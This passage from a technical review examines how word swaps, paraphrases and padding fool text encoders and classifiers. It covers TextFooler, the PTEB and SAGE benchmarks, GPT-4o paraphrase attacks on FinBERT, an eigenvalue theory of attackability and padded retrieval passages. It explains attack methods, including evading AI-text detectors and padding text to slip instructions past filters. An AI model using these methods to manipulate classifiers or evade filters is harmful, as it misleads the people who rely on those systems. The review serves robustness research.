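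The remaining 5% to 15% could overstate or understate how often attacks with true synonyms succeed. Hauser and colleagues note that the strict thresholds also reject many swaps that people accept, so a program with a better supply of synonyms might succeed more often. But some of the remaining successes come from grammatical errors. Word embeddings rate "vote" and "voted" as closer than most synonyms, so the strict version of TextFooler very often swaps one such form for another, and the grammar checker misses most of the resulting errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence into the wrong form in 1,039 sentences, the checker flagged an average of 0.97 errors per sentence.

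A replacement that isn't a synonym can still expose an error in the classifier. In an example from Morris and colleagues, a review begins "Skip the film", and changing "film" to "films" switches the classifier's prediction from negative to positive. The two words aren't synonyms, but no reader would take the altered sentence for praise.

It is reasonable, then, to judge the attacks by whether people still give the text its original label, which is an easier test to pass than whether every word keeps its meaning. Many more of the successful attacks pass this test. People kept the original label for 69% to 93% of the altered texts in Xu and colleagues' study, and for about 96% in Enhos and colleagues'. If a reader still recognises a customer's complaint as a complaint but the classifier labels it as praise, the classifier has made a mistake, however clumsy the wording. The classifiers are fragile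 in this sense, and Xu and colleagues' single-word results suggest that many texts lie close to a decision boundary.

The strict version of TextFooler found a working combination of swaps for at most about one text in seven, so the results do not show that swapping true synonyms usually fools these classifiers. A spammer who only needs to get past a filter can accept an inaccurate phrase such as "bursitis patients in Malaysia", but someone who needs the message to stay accurate has far fewer swaps to choose from.

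## Rewording benchmark texts: the PTEB and SAGE tests

TextFooler searches for the word swaps that do the most damage, but most rewording is not meant to cause errors. Two bank customers, for example, can ask the same question in different words. Several recent studies measure how this ordinary variation affects embedding models. They change test texts without first checking which changes hurt the model. The losses in performance are much smaller than those TextFooler causes, even where the edits are larger.

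### How PTEB rewords a benchmark

MTEB uses the same test texts every time, so developers can tune an encoder to them, and some encoders may have seen them in training. In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) took 20 datasets in 25 languages from MTEB and MMTEB and used Google's Gemma 3 language model to paraphrase the texts. They did this six times with different random seeds and averaged the scores. For the search tasks, they paraphrased only the queries, because the document collections were too large to paraphrase.

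PTEB paraphrases benchmark texts with Gemma, which was chosen from three candidate models. Each model first rated the similarity of sentence pairs that people had already rated, and Gemma's ratings came closest to the human ones. Gemma then scored paraphrases by all three models from 0 to 5. Its own averaged 4.26, slightly below the others' 4.39 and 4.44, but they differed more from the originals and took less time to produce. The number of word edits needed to turn an original into Gemma's paraphrase was 81% of the word count of the longer of the two. By comparison, TextFooler changed 6% to 22% of the words in the texts it used to attack BERT.

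### How far the scores fell

Nine of the English datasets test sentence similarity. People rated how close the two texts in each pair are in meaning, and an encoder's score is the rank correlation between its cosine similarities and those ratings, multiplied by 100. Across five encoders, paraphrasing lowered this score by 3.9 points on average, from 1.7 points for EmbeddingGemma to 5.1 for mxbai-embed-large.

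The change in score varied more across datasets than across encoders. On STS12, scores fell by an average of 10.5 points, and Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter encoder dropped from 81.4 to 67.2. On STS22, the average rose by 0.5. STS22 consists of news articles averaging 461 words, while most of the other datasets have sentences of about ten words. Frank and Afli suggest that each word matters less to the embedding of a long text, which is consistent with mean pooling. But the rise came mostly from EmbeddingGemma, which gained 5.2 points, while the other four encoders lost an average of 0.6.

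The other English tasks used one dataset each:

| Task | Average change (points) | Range across the five encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying customers' questions to a bank (Banking77) | −5.8 | −6.3 to −4.7 |
| Scoring summaries | −3.6 | −5.9 to −2.0 |
| Grouping newsgroup posts by topic | −3.1 | −6.0 to +1.5 |
| Retrieving counterarguments (nDCG@10) | −1.3 | −3.8 to +3.4 |
| Reranking duplicate questions | −1.2 | −2.6 to +0.3 |
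| Deciding whether two tweets mean the same | −0.2 | −4.9 to +4.9 |

The paper prints −0.6 for the tweets, but its five results average −0.2.

Classification scores dropped the most. Classification and summary scoring were the only two of these tasks in which every encoder did worse. Classification also had the largest drop, 3.2 points, in the tests that included other languages. Frank and Afli suspect that classifiers depend on particular keywords, which a paraphrase may remove. Retrieval was less affected, but the test reworded only the queries, and in a real search the wording of the documents could vary too.

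Larger encoders were not clearly more robust to paraphrasing. It lowered the Qwen3 encoder's sentence similarity score by 4.2 points with 0.6 billion parameters, 5.5 with 4 billion and 5.0 with 8 billion. The largest still scored best on the paraphrases because it had scored higher on the original texts. A follow-up, *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (Frank and Afli, 2026), compared 14 encoders of different sizes from three families. Besides paraphrasing, HTEB alters texts in seven other ways, including summarising, expanding and translating them. The gap in scores between original and altered texts stayed at around five points for most sizes, although the larger encoders lost less from translation.

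### What a fall in the benchmark score includes

A rating of 4.26 out of 5 means that some paraphrases lost part of the original's meaning. Gemma, the model that wrote the paraphrases, also gave this rating. Three other language models gave the same paraphrases averages of 4.22, 4.52 and 4.68, so Gemma did not rate its own paraphrases unusually high. People rated paraphrases only in eight languages other than English, and their average rating was 4.05. The averages by language ranged from 3.34 in Hausa, where 13% of the pairs scored zero, to 4.43 in Arabic.

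In Frank and Afli's HTEB, people rated English paraphrases at 4.07 on a scale from 1 to 5. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 on a differently worded five-point scale. The paraphrases therefore seem to have kept more of the meaning than TextFooler's swaps did, even though they changed far more words.

Paraphrases that lose meaning can distort scores because the benchmark keeps the original answers. If people rated two sentences as nearly identical and a paraphrase drops a detail from one, an encoder that detects the difference will give the pair a lower similarity and lose points for it. For HTEB, people rated pairs from one similarity dataset before and after paraphrasing, on a scale from 0 to 5. The average hardly moved, from 2.36 to 2.28, but the typical pair's rating changed by 0.65, up or down. Some of that change comes from inconsistent rating. The rest would lower even a perfect encoder's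 score, so the 3.9-point fall probably overstates the encoders' errors.

The fall in score also doesn't measure how far the embeddings moved, because rank correlation depends only on the order of the pairs. If paraphrasing lowered every cosine by 0.1, neither the order nor the score would change. But if many pairs had nearly equal cosines, shifts of 0.01 could reorder them and lower the score a great deal. Accuracy can also hide changes, because gains offset losses. A fall of 5.8 points on Banking77 could mean that 5.8% of the questions went from right to wrong, or that 10% did while 4.2% went from wrong to right.

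HTEB directly measures how far an embedding moves when its text is altered. For each altered text that people had rated, Frank and Afli used a recent encoder from the company Jina to calculate one minus the cosine between its embedding and the original's. For most kinds of change, the rank correlation between this distance and the quality rating was about −0.2. Better paraphrases moved the embedding slightly less, but embeddings also moved substantially when people thought the meaning was intact. The ratings are averages from three people, and their noise weakens any correlation, so the true link may be somewhat stronger.

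### SAGE and its very low robustness scores

Another benchmark, *SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025), seems to show far greater fragility. It scores encoders from 0 to 1 on "transformation robustness", and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small scored 0.011.

The test uses biomedical papers, news articles and US bills, each with a summary. Three edits damage the surface of a document: randomly capitalizing a quarter of its characters, deleting every tenth character, and replacing some letters with digits, as in "t3xt". The paper also gives synonym replacement as an example of a surface edit, and Frank and Afli describe SAGE as using it, but the paper's detailed list of edits does not include it. Three more edits are meant to change the meaning: shuffling the sentences, shuffling all the words, and adding or removing negations.

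The encoder embeds the original, the summary and all six altered versions. Goel and colleagues then check three conditions on their cosine similarities to the original:

1. The summary scores higher than every version with a changed meaning.
2. Every version with surface damage scores higher than the summary.
3. Every version with surface damage scores higher than every version with a changed meaning.

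The paper defines the final score in two ways. In the main text it is the share of documents that meet all three conditions at once, and in the appendix it is the average of the three separate shares. The results fit the appendix's definition better, because several very different methods score almost exactly a third on some datasets. The average would produce that score if those methods nearly always met one condition and almost never met the other two.

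| Method | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| Levenshtein ratio (counts matching characters) | 0.333 |
| Google gemini-embedding-001 | 0.319 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.243 |
| Voyage voyage-3-large | 0.229 |
| Cohere embed-v4.0 | 0.070 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.011 |

An encoder can fail all three conditions, and so score zero on a document, even when every similarity is at least 0.80. Suppose the surface edits leave similarities of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.80, the summary scores 0.82, and the versions with changed meaning score 0.98, 0.97 and 0.88. The first condition fails because the document with its sentences reordered resembles the original more than a short summary does. The second fails by 0.02. The third fails because deleting letters moved the embedding more than adding "not" did. TextFooler's sentence encoder similarly let opposites through.

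This is why scores can be near zero in SAGE yet fall only a few points in PTEB. SAGE gives no credit for a near miss, while PTEB's correlation falls gradually as more pairs change rank. The edits also differ, since Gemma's paraphrases consist of ordinary words, while deleting every tenth character leaves misspellings that a tokenizer breaks into unfamiliar pieces. It is also debatable whether an encoder should meet the first condition, because a news report with its sentences shuffled contains more of the original information than its summary. A method that only counts matching characters scored highest, so the score is a poor guide to how well an encoder handles meaning.

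### Synonyms alone, at fixed rates

Some studies from 2026 test synonym substitution on its own, which neither PTEB nor SAGE does. Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *CDAE*, replaced between 10% and 90% of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in 3,000 short sentences with random WordNet synonyms. They measured the cosine similarity between each original and its altered version, then checked whether the altered sentence was still closer to its original than to the other 2,999.

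With up to about 30% of these words replaced, every encoder found the right original nearly every time. With 90% replaced, the average cosine was 0.79 for plain BERT and 0.81 for SimCSE, a version of BERT further trained to compare sentences. Yet SimCSE found the right original about 84% of the time and BERT only about 46%, likely because BERT's vectors are crowded together (anisotropy), so a cosine of 0.79 stands out less. At 90% replacement, many sentences had probably also changed meaning, since the program, like PWWS, did not check which sense of a word was meant.

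Synonym replacement was still the mildest change in the study. Deleting 90% of the same words lowered SimCSE's average cosine to 0.67. Heydari and colleagues also trained a small network to undo such changes. It raised the cosine under 90% synonym replacement to 0.85, but they did not test whether this improved any practical task.

Rewording often had little effect on classifiers. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that identifies a medical study's design, such as a randomised trial. They replaced medical terms with synonyms from a specialist vocabulary, such as "large intestine cancer" for "colorectal cancer". Replacing 30% of the terms had little effect. Replacing more did greater harm, and substituting a different disease or drug did more harm than using a synonym.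 Neither kind of substitution should affect a classifier of study design, so some of its decisions evidently depended on the topic.

Another classifier, in *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026), lost less than about 6 points of accuracy on text written by the language model GPT-2 when WordNet synonyms replaced every replaceable word. Paraphrasing whole sentences lowered its accuracy more.

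The effect of a swap also depends on which features of the text the system uses. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) compares programs that detect AI-written text after synonyms have replaced a median of 21% of the words. Detectors trained as classifiers performed almost as well as before. Binoculars, which calculates how predictable each word is to a language model, went from catching 74% of AI texts to catching 30%, at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of human texts. AI text consists largely of very predictable words, and a synonym is usually less predictable than the word it replaces. The paper's explanation for the trained detectors is less convincing. It says that they rely on word choice and style, which synonyms leave intact, but replacing a word with a synonym changes the word choice.

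In *Where are the Hidden Gems?*, Arkoh, Feitosa and Assunção (2026) trained classifiers to find discussions of software design, then replaced words in the test messages with similar ones. They hoped this would help by bringing the messages closer to the vocabulary of the training data. They concluded that it left predictions "largely unaffected", but their results on messages from the programming site GitHub do not match that summary. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random design message above a random message of another kind, where 0.5 is guessing. On 1,000 GitHub messages, it fell from 0.872 to 0.795 for the encoder XLNet and from 0.800 to 0.707 for BERT. The changes were smaller on two other datasets, but XLNet's scores there started at only 0.607 and 0.645, so they had much less room to fall.

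### The average rewording and the worst one

These studies measure the average effect of rewording a text without trying to cause an error, but an attacker needs only one rewording that works. *S-GBT* (2026), a paper on defences, gives a standard definition of robustness in this worst case. Each word has a set of synonyms, and the classifier is robust on a text only if it correctly labels the original and every version made by replacing one or more words with their synonyms. A ten-word sentence with four synonyms for each word has 5¹⁰ versions, or nearly ten million, including the original.

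Suppose the classifier mislabels 1% of the versions of every text. A benchmark that picks one version of each text at random would show accuracy falling by one percentage point. An attacker who tries 200 random versions of one text would find a mislabelled one with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%, if the tries are independent. An attacker who can see the classifier's scores would usually need fewer tries. In TextFooler's tests, choosing which words to replace reduced accuracy far more than replacing words at random positions.

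PTEB's six runs do not close this gap, because PTEB averages their results. On Banking77, each encoder's accuracy had a standard deviation of less than half a point across the runs, but different questions could have been misclassified each time. If so, the share of questions misclassified at least once in six runs would be well above the average error rate.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) measures the worst case on the embedding itself. It starts from a fixed list of edits that preserve meaning, such as synonym swaps, and takes the largest squared distance that any of them moves the embedding. For embeddings of length 1, this is 2 − 2s, where s is the lowest cosine between the original and an edited text. An encoder that gave every text the same vector would make this distance zero, so the paper also takes the smallest squared distance produced by edits that change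 the meaning, such as a negation or a different name, and requires this second distance to be larger than the first. SAGE's third condition is the same requirement, with typographical damage in place of synonyms.

In *Distance-to-Distance Ratio*, Qureshi, Rice and Wolpert (2026) took 500 excerpts, averaging 46 words, from *Dracula* and a book about computer crime, and replaced one word in each with either a synonym or a random word. In one excerpt, the police's "good relations" with business became "right relations" (synonym) or "than relations" (random). With mean pooling on a GPT-style model, the two groups' average cosine similarity to the original differed by at most 0.00006. The similarity depended much more on the excerpt than on whether the new word was a synonym.

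## Paraphrases that change a financial sentiment label

PTEB measures how an ordinary paraphrase affects an encoder. An attacker can instead have a language model write many paraphrases and use the most damaging one. Researchers have tried this on financial sentiment classifiers, which label a sentence of company news as positive, negative or neutral. Some hedge funds make split-second trades on such labels, so companies have a reason to influence the labels. *Sentiment spin* (Leippold, 2023) notes that companies are already adapting their disclosures to suit machine readers.

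Leippold had GPT-3, an early large language model, reword sentences from the Financial PhraseBank, a collection of financial news sentences labelled by people. Rewording negative sentences fooled keyword methods almost 99% of the time. These methods look words up in a dictionary of positive and negative terms. Classifiers based on BERT withstood the rewording.

In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Turetken (2024) used GPT-4o to attack FinBERT, a version of BERT trained on financial text, and FinGPT, a large language model adapted to finance. The attacks changed the labels the models assigned to many sentences in three datasets. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Banking & Finance* in 2026.

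### How the attack chooses a paraphrase

*How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, tommijohnsen's review of the journal version, describes the procedure. GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases of a sentence. The attacker measures each paraphrase's similarity to the original under GPT-4o and under the target model, then divides the first by the second. A high ratio means the paraphrase is close to the original under GPT-4o but far from it under the target model. GPT-4o then checks that the sentiment is unchanged, and the attacker tries only the top three candidates.

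Suppose one paraphrase has a similarity to the original of 0.96 under GPT-4o and 0.80 under FinBERT, and another has 0.95 and 0.50. Their ratios are 1.2 and 1.9, so the attack selects the second. A third paraphrase with similarities of 0.80 and 0.40 would have a ratio of 2.0 and beat both, even though it is further from the original under GPT-4o. The ratio sets no minimum similarity, so the attack relies heavily on the final check.

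The review calls this a black-box attack because it uses no gradients, while Leippold and Turetken call it white-box. "White-box" fits better because the attacker needs the target's embeddings, which a service that returns only labels would not supply. According to Can Türetken's master's thesis, *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization* (2024), where the method first appeared, the attacker does not need to know the correct labels.

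The review gives these shares of changed labels:

| Dataset | FinBERT | FinGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank | 30% | 22% |
| Twitter Financial News Sentiment | 54% | Low forties |
| SEntFiN (financial news) | 50% | Low forties |

On the PhraseBank, FinBERT's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 71.0% and FinGPT's from 99.2% to 78.5%. FinBERT was trained on the PhraseBank, so the other two datasets are probably a better guide to how it would perform in practice.

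This attack tries three candidates per sentence, and its rates are well below those of the original TextFooler but well above those of TextFooler's strict version. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 93.4% success rate for a different attack, also tested on FinBERT and the PhraseBank. Looser rules about preserving meaning could explain part of the gap, as with the word-swap attacks.

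### Which rewordings worked

In one original sentence, operating profit "rose 10 percent" to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million. In the paraphrase, it "increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million", and the label changes from positive to neutral. The paraphrase omits the percentage, but the reader can work it out from the two figures.

tommijohnsen lists three weaknesses that the attack exposed. The classifiers rely on words such as "rose" and "down", and often fail when a sentence gives the same two figures without them. (The operating profit example must have another cause, since its paraphrase still contains "increased" and "up".) They also mishandle good news about bad things. If a company "narrowed its net loss" and the paraphrase says that the loss "fell", FinBERT changes its label from positive to negative. And one word can outweigh its context. A neutral forecast that sales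 will be between two figures becomes negative for FinBERT when the paraphrase has them "fall between" the same figures.

When the attack changed FinGPT's labels, it mostly changed them to neutral. On the Twitter and SEntFiN datasets, about 35% of FinGPT's positive labels became neutral and fewer than 11% became negative. FinBERT's labels changed from positive to negative more often, over 20% of the time on the PhraseBank. A trading program may miss a trade if a label becomes neutral, and may bet in the wrong direction if the label is reversed.

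klementoninvesting, in *tripping up sentiment indicators*, doubts that outsiders could exploit this, because funds take their text from official news feeds and an attacker would have to break into one. That is a good objection for outsiders, but a company writes its own press releases. It can try out several honest wordings on a classifier and publish the one that gets the best label.

### One encoder sets the limit, another sets the label

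The attack works because a paraphrase can change a text's embedding by different amounts in two models. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) analyses this difference mathematically. The target model's embedding feeds a linear classifier, and a separate reference encoder is used to define what counts as a paraphrase. The attacker may use any text whose reference embedding lies within a distance η (eta) of the original's. Since the reference embeddings have length 1, this is equivalent to a cosine similarity of at least 1 − η²/2. This is a firm limit, unlike the ratio in the GPT-4o attack.

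We then need to find how far the target's embedding can move while the text stays within the limit. The general bound on score changes from the first section doesn't apply here, because it requires the same encoder to supply both the similarity and the score. Changing "narrowed" to "fell" may hardly move the embedding from a general-purpose encoder, but it moves the embedding a long way if the encoder was trained to separate good news from bad.

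### Why the largest move is an eigenvalue problem

Real edits change whole words, but calculus requires gradual changes. The theory therefore assumes that an attacker can apply any amount of an edit, such as a tenth. With two possible edits, the vector u = (u₁, u₂) records how much of each the attacker applies, and (0, 0) represents the original text.

For small amounts, an embedding moves by roughly Ju, where the matrix J, the Jacobian, records how fast each number in the embedding changes as the attacker applies each edit. The squared length of that move is the dot product of Ju with itself, which equals uᵀ(JᵀJ)u. Each encoder has its own Jacobian. If A is the target's JᵀJ and B is the reference's, the squared lengths of their moves are uᵀAu and uᵀBu, respectively.

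The attacker wants to maximize uᵀAu while keeping uᵀBu at or below η². Doubling u quadruples both, so the attacker should always scale u until uᵀBu equals η², which leaves only the direction of u to choose. The best direction gives the highest ratio of uᵀAu to uᵀBu, and λ (lambda) denotes that ratio.

By the definition of λ, the quantity uᵀAu − λuᵀBu is zero in the best direction and never above zero in any other. It is therefore at its maximum in the best direction, where its slope must be zero. The slope is 2Au − 2λBu, so

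Au = λBu

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem. In the ordinary kind, Au = λu, the solutions are the vectors that A stretches without turning. Here B accounts for how much each direction adds to the reference distance. The attacker wants the solution with the largest λ. The target's embedding can then move by at most η√λ.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call the largest λ the attackability index of the text. The index does not depend on how one numbers or scales the edits, but it requires every edit to move the reference embedding at least slightly. An edit that moved the target but not the reference would make the ratio infinite, so in their experiments they add a small constant to B's diagonal.

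### An example with two edits

Suppose the first edit reorders a clause and the second replaces "narrowed" with "fell". One unit of each has these invented effects:

| Edit | Reference moves by | Target moves by | Squared target move ÷ squared reference move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the clause | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Narrowed" to "fell" | 0.1 | 2 | 400 |

Suppose also that the two edits move the embedding in perpendicular directions in each encoder. Then A and B are both diagonal, with entries 1 and 4 for A and 1 and 0.01 for B. The equation Au = λBu splits into u₁ = λu₁ and 4u₂ = 0.01λu₂. The solutions are λ = 1, which uses only the first edit, and λ = 400, which uses only the second.

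If the limit is η = 0.05, a cosine similarity of about 0.999 under the reference, the first edit alone can move the target by 0.05. The second edit alone can be applied at half a unit, which moves the reference by 0.05 and the target by 1.0, or 20 times as far (the square root of 400). A mixture moves the target less than the second edit alone, because the first edit moves the target less for the same movement in the reference.

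### When the move changes the label

A linear classifier's score changes only when the embedding moves along its weight vector w, which we can take to have length 1. In the example, let the first edit change the first number of the target's embedding and the second edit change the second.

If w = (0.6, 0.8), a unit of the first edit changes the score by 0.6, and a unit of the second changes it by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. To find the largest possible change, square each of these rates, divide by the matching entry of B, and add the results:

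Σ = 0.6² / 1 + 1.6² / 0.01 = 256.36

The largest score change within the limit is η√Σ, which here is 0.05 × 16.01, or 0.80. This is enough to change the label of a text with a decision margin of 0.5.

If w = (1, 0), the second edit has no effect on the score. Σ is then 1, the score can change by at most 0.05, and the label can't change. The target's embedding can still move by 1.0, but that movement is parallel to the decision boundary.

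When B is not diagonal, the formula is Σ = gᵀB⁻¹g, where g lists the rates at which the edits change the score. Within the linear approximation, some allowed edit still changes the label exactly when η√Σ is greater than the margin. Dividing the margin by √Σ gives the smallest limit η at which the label can change, which the paper calls Z. In the example, Z is 0.03 for the first classifier and 0.5 for the second. Σ is never larger than λ, so a text whose margin is at least η√λ is safe whichever way the classifier's weights point.

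### How far real paraphrases are from the theory

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the theory on FinBERT, with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as the reference encoder. They drew 200 sentences from the PhraseBank on which all annotators had agreed, and kept the 190 that FinBERT labelled correctly. Because FinBERT has three labels, they measured the margin between the score of the correct label and the higher score of the other two.

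They built the gradual edits in two ways. The first replaces each token with a blend of the whole vocabulary, with almost all the weight on the original token, and shifts the blend in 32 random directions. The second, which covers 185 of the sentences, uses real paraphrases from Leippold and Turetken's attack, usually about 35 per sentence, and treats the move from the original to each paraphrase as one edit.

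The largest possible move in FinBERT's embedding (√λ) was typically about 11 times the largest change in its score (√Σ) with blended tokens, and 5 times with paraphrases. This made the guarantee based on λ almost useless in practice. It allows for movement in the worst possible direction, and most of that movement did not affect the label.

The linear approximation held only for very small edits. In the test with blended tokens, it matched FinBERT's actual scores up to an η of about 0.03, after which the score moved less than predicted. Even this required a looser blend, with 42% of the weight on the original token, because the approximation failed much sooner with nearly pure tokens. No generated paraphrase was within the limit until η reached about 0.25, more than eight times higher, so an attacker using real words cannot make edits small enough for the approximation to hold.

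The approximation is also least reliable where it predicts the most damage. In the two-edit example, a limit of 0.05 allows 0.05 units of the first edit but 0.5 units of the second, because the second hardly moves the reference. The embedding may no longer move in proportion to an edit that large. The paper's error bound accordingly grows as the smallest eigenvalue of B shrinks.

For the largest limits tested, the linear theory predicted that an attacker could change the label of about 97% of the sentences when it used the paraphrases as edits. Actual paraphrases changed far fewer:

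| Paraphrases tried per sentence | Sentences whose label changed |
|---|---|
| 4 | About 11% |
| 25 | About 31% |
| All available | About 39% |

The linear model can combine the paraphrases in any amounts, including negative ones, such as 0.7 of one paraphrase minus 0.4 of another. If the two are close together under the reference but not under FinBERT, such a combination is very effective in the linear model, but no sentence corresponds to it. The real paraphrases also left the most damaging direction mostly unexplored.

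A better search might find more label changes. One success proves that a text is vulnerable, if the reference is right about its meaning, but a failure rules out only the candidates tried. If a search fails on 100 randomly chosen sentences, we can be 95% confident that it would succeed on no more than about 3% of such sentences, though a different search might succeed on more. Trying enough paraphrases to cover the whole neighbourhood is impractical because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of directions.

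Z did better at ranking sentences than at predicting exact distances. The researchers compared vulnerable sentences, which had a label-changing paraphrase within a typical distance, with sentences that had none within that distance. Z was lower for the vulnerable sentence in 91% of pairs. The rank correlation between Z and the distance to the nearest label-changing paraphrase was 0.58.

This test is weaker than it seems because it calculates Z from the same paraphrases whose effects Z is supposed to predict. When one of those paraphrases changes the label, the linear model already includes it as an edit, so Z can hardly exceed that paraphrase's distance. A stronger test would calculate Z from some paraphrases and predict the effects of others. It would also compare Z with the plain decision margin, which may rank the sentences nearly as well and needs no reference encoder.

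The correlation of 0.58 is for 184 of the 185 sentences, described as those whose label changed, yet the search changed the label of only 39%. The search may have stopped at a shorter distance, and it counted only changes towards the nearest rival label, but the paper does not explain the difference.

### When the reference is wrong about meaning

The theory assumes that an edit preserves meaning if it barely moves the reference embedding. But a close relative of the reference encoder used here, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, hardly distinguished synonyms from opposites in Chiang and Lee's audit. Replacing "profit" with "loss" might therefore stay within the limit. A classifier that then changed its label would be right, but the change would count as a successful attack under the theory. Such errors will be more than occasional noise, because the attacker searches for edits that move the reference embedding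 as little as possible, including those that change the meaning.

Machine-written paraphrases can change a sentence's meaning enough to change its correct label. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) lists candidate paraphrases of a negative PhraseBank sentence about job cuts. In one, the company is cutting "a maximum of 10 jobs", in another "at least ten", and in a third it "reduced the reduction of ten jobs". The third is arguably good news, so labeling it positive would not be a mistake.

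Leippold and Turetken's extra check on sentiment should catch some of these cases. But GPT-4o writes the paraphrases, supplies the reference similarity and approves the result, so an error in interpreting a sentence could survive all three steps. The printed examples are therefore more convincing than the overall percentages. Readers can check for themselves that a loss that "fell" is good news and that FinBERT was wrong to label it negative.

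FinBERT also makes the opposite error, keeping its label when a change in wording reverses the news. *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* (Cioboata and Bildea, 2026) used language models to select sentences that named a company or other financial entity and gave a figure for its performance. It then replaced terms such as "profit" with "loss" and "revenue" with "cost", leaving all names and numbers unchanged. The attack fooled FinBERT on 90.85% of these sentences, and FinBERT often kept its original label.

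## Search passages padded with related and unrelated text

Unlike word swaps, context padding leaves every word of the passage in place. A reader can still find the answer in it, but a search engine that stores one embedding per document may miss it. Much padding is accidental, because programs that extract articles from web pages also keep some of the surrounding menus, comments and boilerplate. Attackers also pad text to raise a document's rank or to get an instruction past a security filter. The padding in the experiments here was not chosen for its effect, and it mostly makes the passage harder to find.

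### 41,371 passages, padded in 36 ways

The most detailed test is in *Investigating the Robustness of Embedding Models on Noisy Input Texts* (Dinzinger, Caspari and colleagues, 2025). It used 41,371 passages from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and short web passages that answer them. The passages average about 72 tokens and contain little besides the answer. The researchers put each passage at the start, middle or end of a document and filled the rest with text from other web pages, up to a set length between 100 and 4,000 tokens.

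On-topic padding came from pages that MS MARCO lists for the same query but marks as "not selected", and off-topic padding came from random pages. The combinations made 36 versions of the collection. In each version, the padded documents competed with about 159,000 unpadded MS MARCO passages that answered none of the queries.

Six encoders then searched these collections. Three of them accept at most 512 tokens, so their longest documents had 500. The table gives nDCG@10 for four of the six at that length, where the original passage makes up 14% of the document:

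| Encoder | Passage alone | On-topic: start | On-topic: middle | On-topic: end | Off-topic: start | Off-topic: middle | Off-topic: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic M | 79.6% | 80.0% | 68.2% | 62.5% | 46.5% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Jina v3 | 77.3% | 75.7% | 67.6% | 70.1% | 31.2% | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| GTE Qwen2 1.5B | 77.8% | 74.8% | 74.5% | 76.5% | 11.3% | 6.0% | 25.9% |
| GTE Qwen2 7B | 83.0% | 81.6% | 77.4% | 77.0% | 37.4% | 13.3% | 23.0% |

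With the passage in the middle, all six encoders scored at least 62% with on-topic padding and at most 14% with off-topic padding. Arctic M, for example, scored 68.2% and 6.4%, respectively.

A score of 6.4% means that the right document had dropped out of the top ten results for most queries. Each query has one right document, which scores 1 if it ranks first, 0.289 if it ranks tenth, and 0 if it ranks lower. An average of 0.064 therefore means that the right document reached the top ten for between 6.4% and 22% of queries.

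Even small amounts of off-topic text lowered scores. In the 100-token documents, about 28 tokens of off-topic padding, or a sentence or two, cost Arctic M between 7 and 14 points. On-topic padding of the same length made almost no difference, and it slightly raised the score for four of the six encoders when it followed the passage.

### Why the subject of the padding matters so much

The padding formula from the first section explains most of this. For a passage of n tokens and padding of m tokens, whose similarities to the query are t and u, it gives a score of

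(nt + mu) / √(n² + m² + 2nmc)

where c is the similarity between the passage and the padding. Suppose that a 72-token passage scores 0.70 against its query. As in the first section, let c be 0.1 for off-topic padding and 0.6 for on-topic padding, and let u be 0.05 and 0.5.

| Total tokens | Off-topic: similarity to the passage | Off-topic: score against the query | On-topic: similarity to the passage | On-topic: score against the query |
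|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 500 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 4,000 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

On-topic padding also moves the embedding far from the original, to a similarity of 0.69 at 500 tokens, but the score falls by only 0.14 because the added text is close to the query. Off-topic padding moves the embedding further, in a direction unrelated to the query, and removes almost all of the score.

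How far a padded document falls in rank depends on the scores of the competing passages. If the best of them scores 0.60, a document at 0.65 stays first, one at 0.56 drops a little, and one at 0.16 falls below any passage even loosely about the subject. Arctic M lost up to 14 points from 28 tokens of padding, which suggests that many correct passages had scored only slightly higher than the competing ones.

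Dinzinger and colleagues measured how much padding lowered similarity scores as well as ranks for Arctic M and GTE Qwen2 1.5B. To make the two encoders comparable, they divided each drop in similarity by the standard deviation of similarities across the collection. Off-topic padding lowered similarity about ten times as much as on-topic padding.

The experiment's design probably widens the gap between on-topic and off-topic padding. A page that MS MARCO lists for a query may help to answer it even if the annotators did not select it, so on-topic padding can add relevant material as well as dilute the passage. With 228 tokens of on-topic text after the passage, Arctic M scored 81.5%, higher than for the passage alone. The documents with off-topic padding had to compete with clean passages, and their scores might have fallen less if every document in the collection had carried the same amount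 of unrelated text. The experiment is still a fair model of a single padded page among ordinary ones.

The contrast doesn't depend on plain averaging, either. All six encoders show it, including Arctic M, which uses the first token's vector instead.

### Start, middle or end

For Arctic M, the figure was 46.5% or 4.3% depending on the passage's position, which the formula ignores. When the passage comes last, all of the padding comes before it, and most encoders give more weight to earlier text.

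In the placeholder tests by Lee and colleagues, filler at the start of a document lowered its similarity to the original by up to 12.3% more than filler at the end, and by up to 8.5% more than filler in the middle. Similarly, removing the first half of the sentences left a median similarity 10.6% lower than removing the last half.

Lee and colleagues shuffled the sentences of each document before encoding it, to test whether the encoders gave early sentences more weight only because writers often put the main point first. Whichever sentence came first after shuffling still got more weight than the rest.

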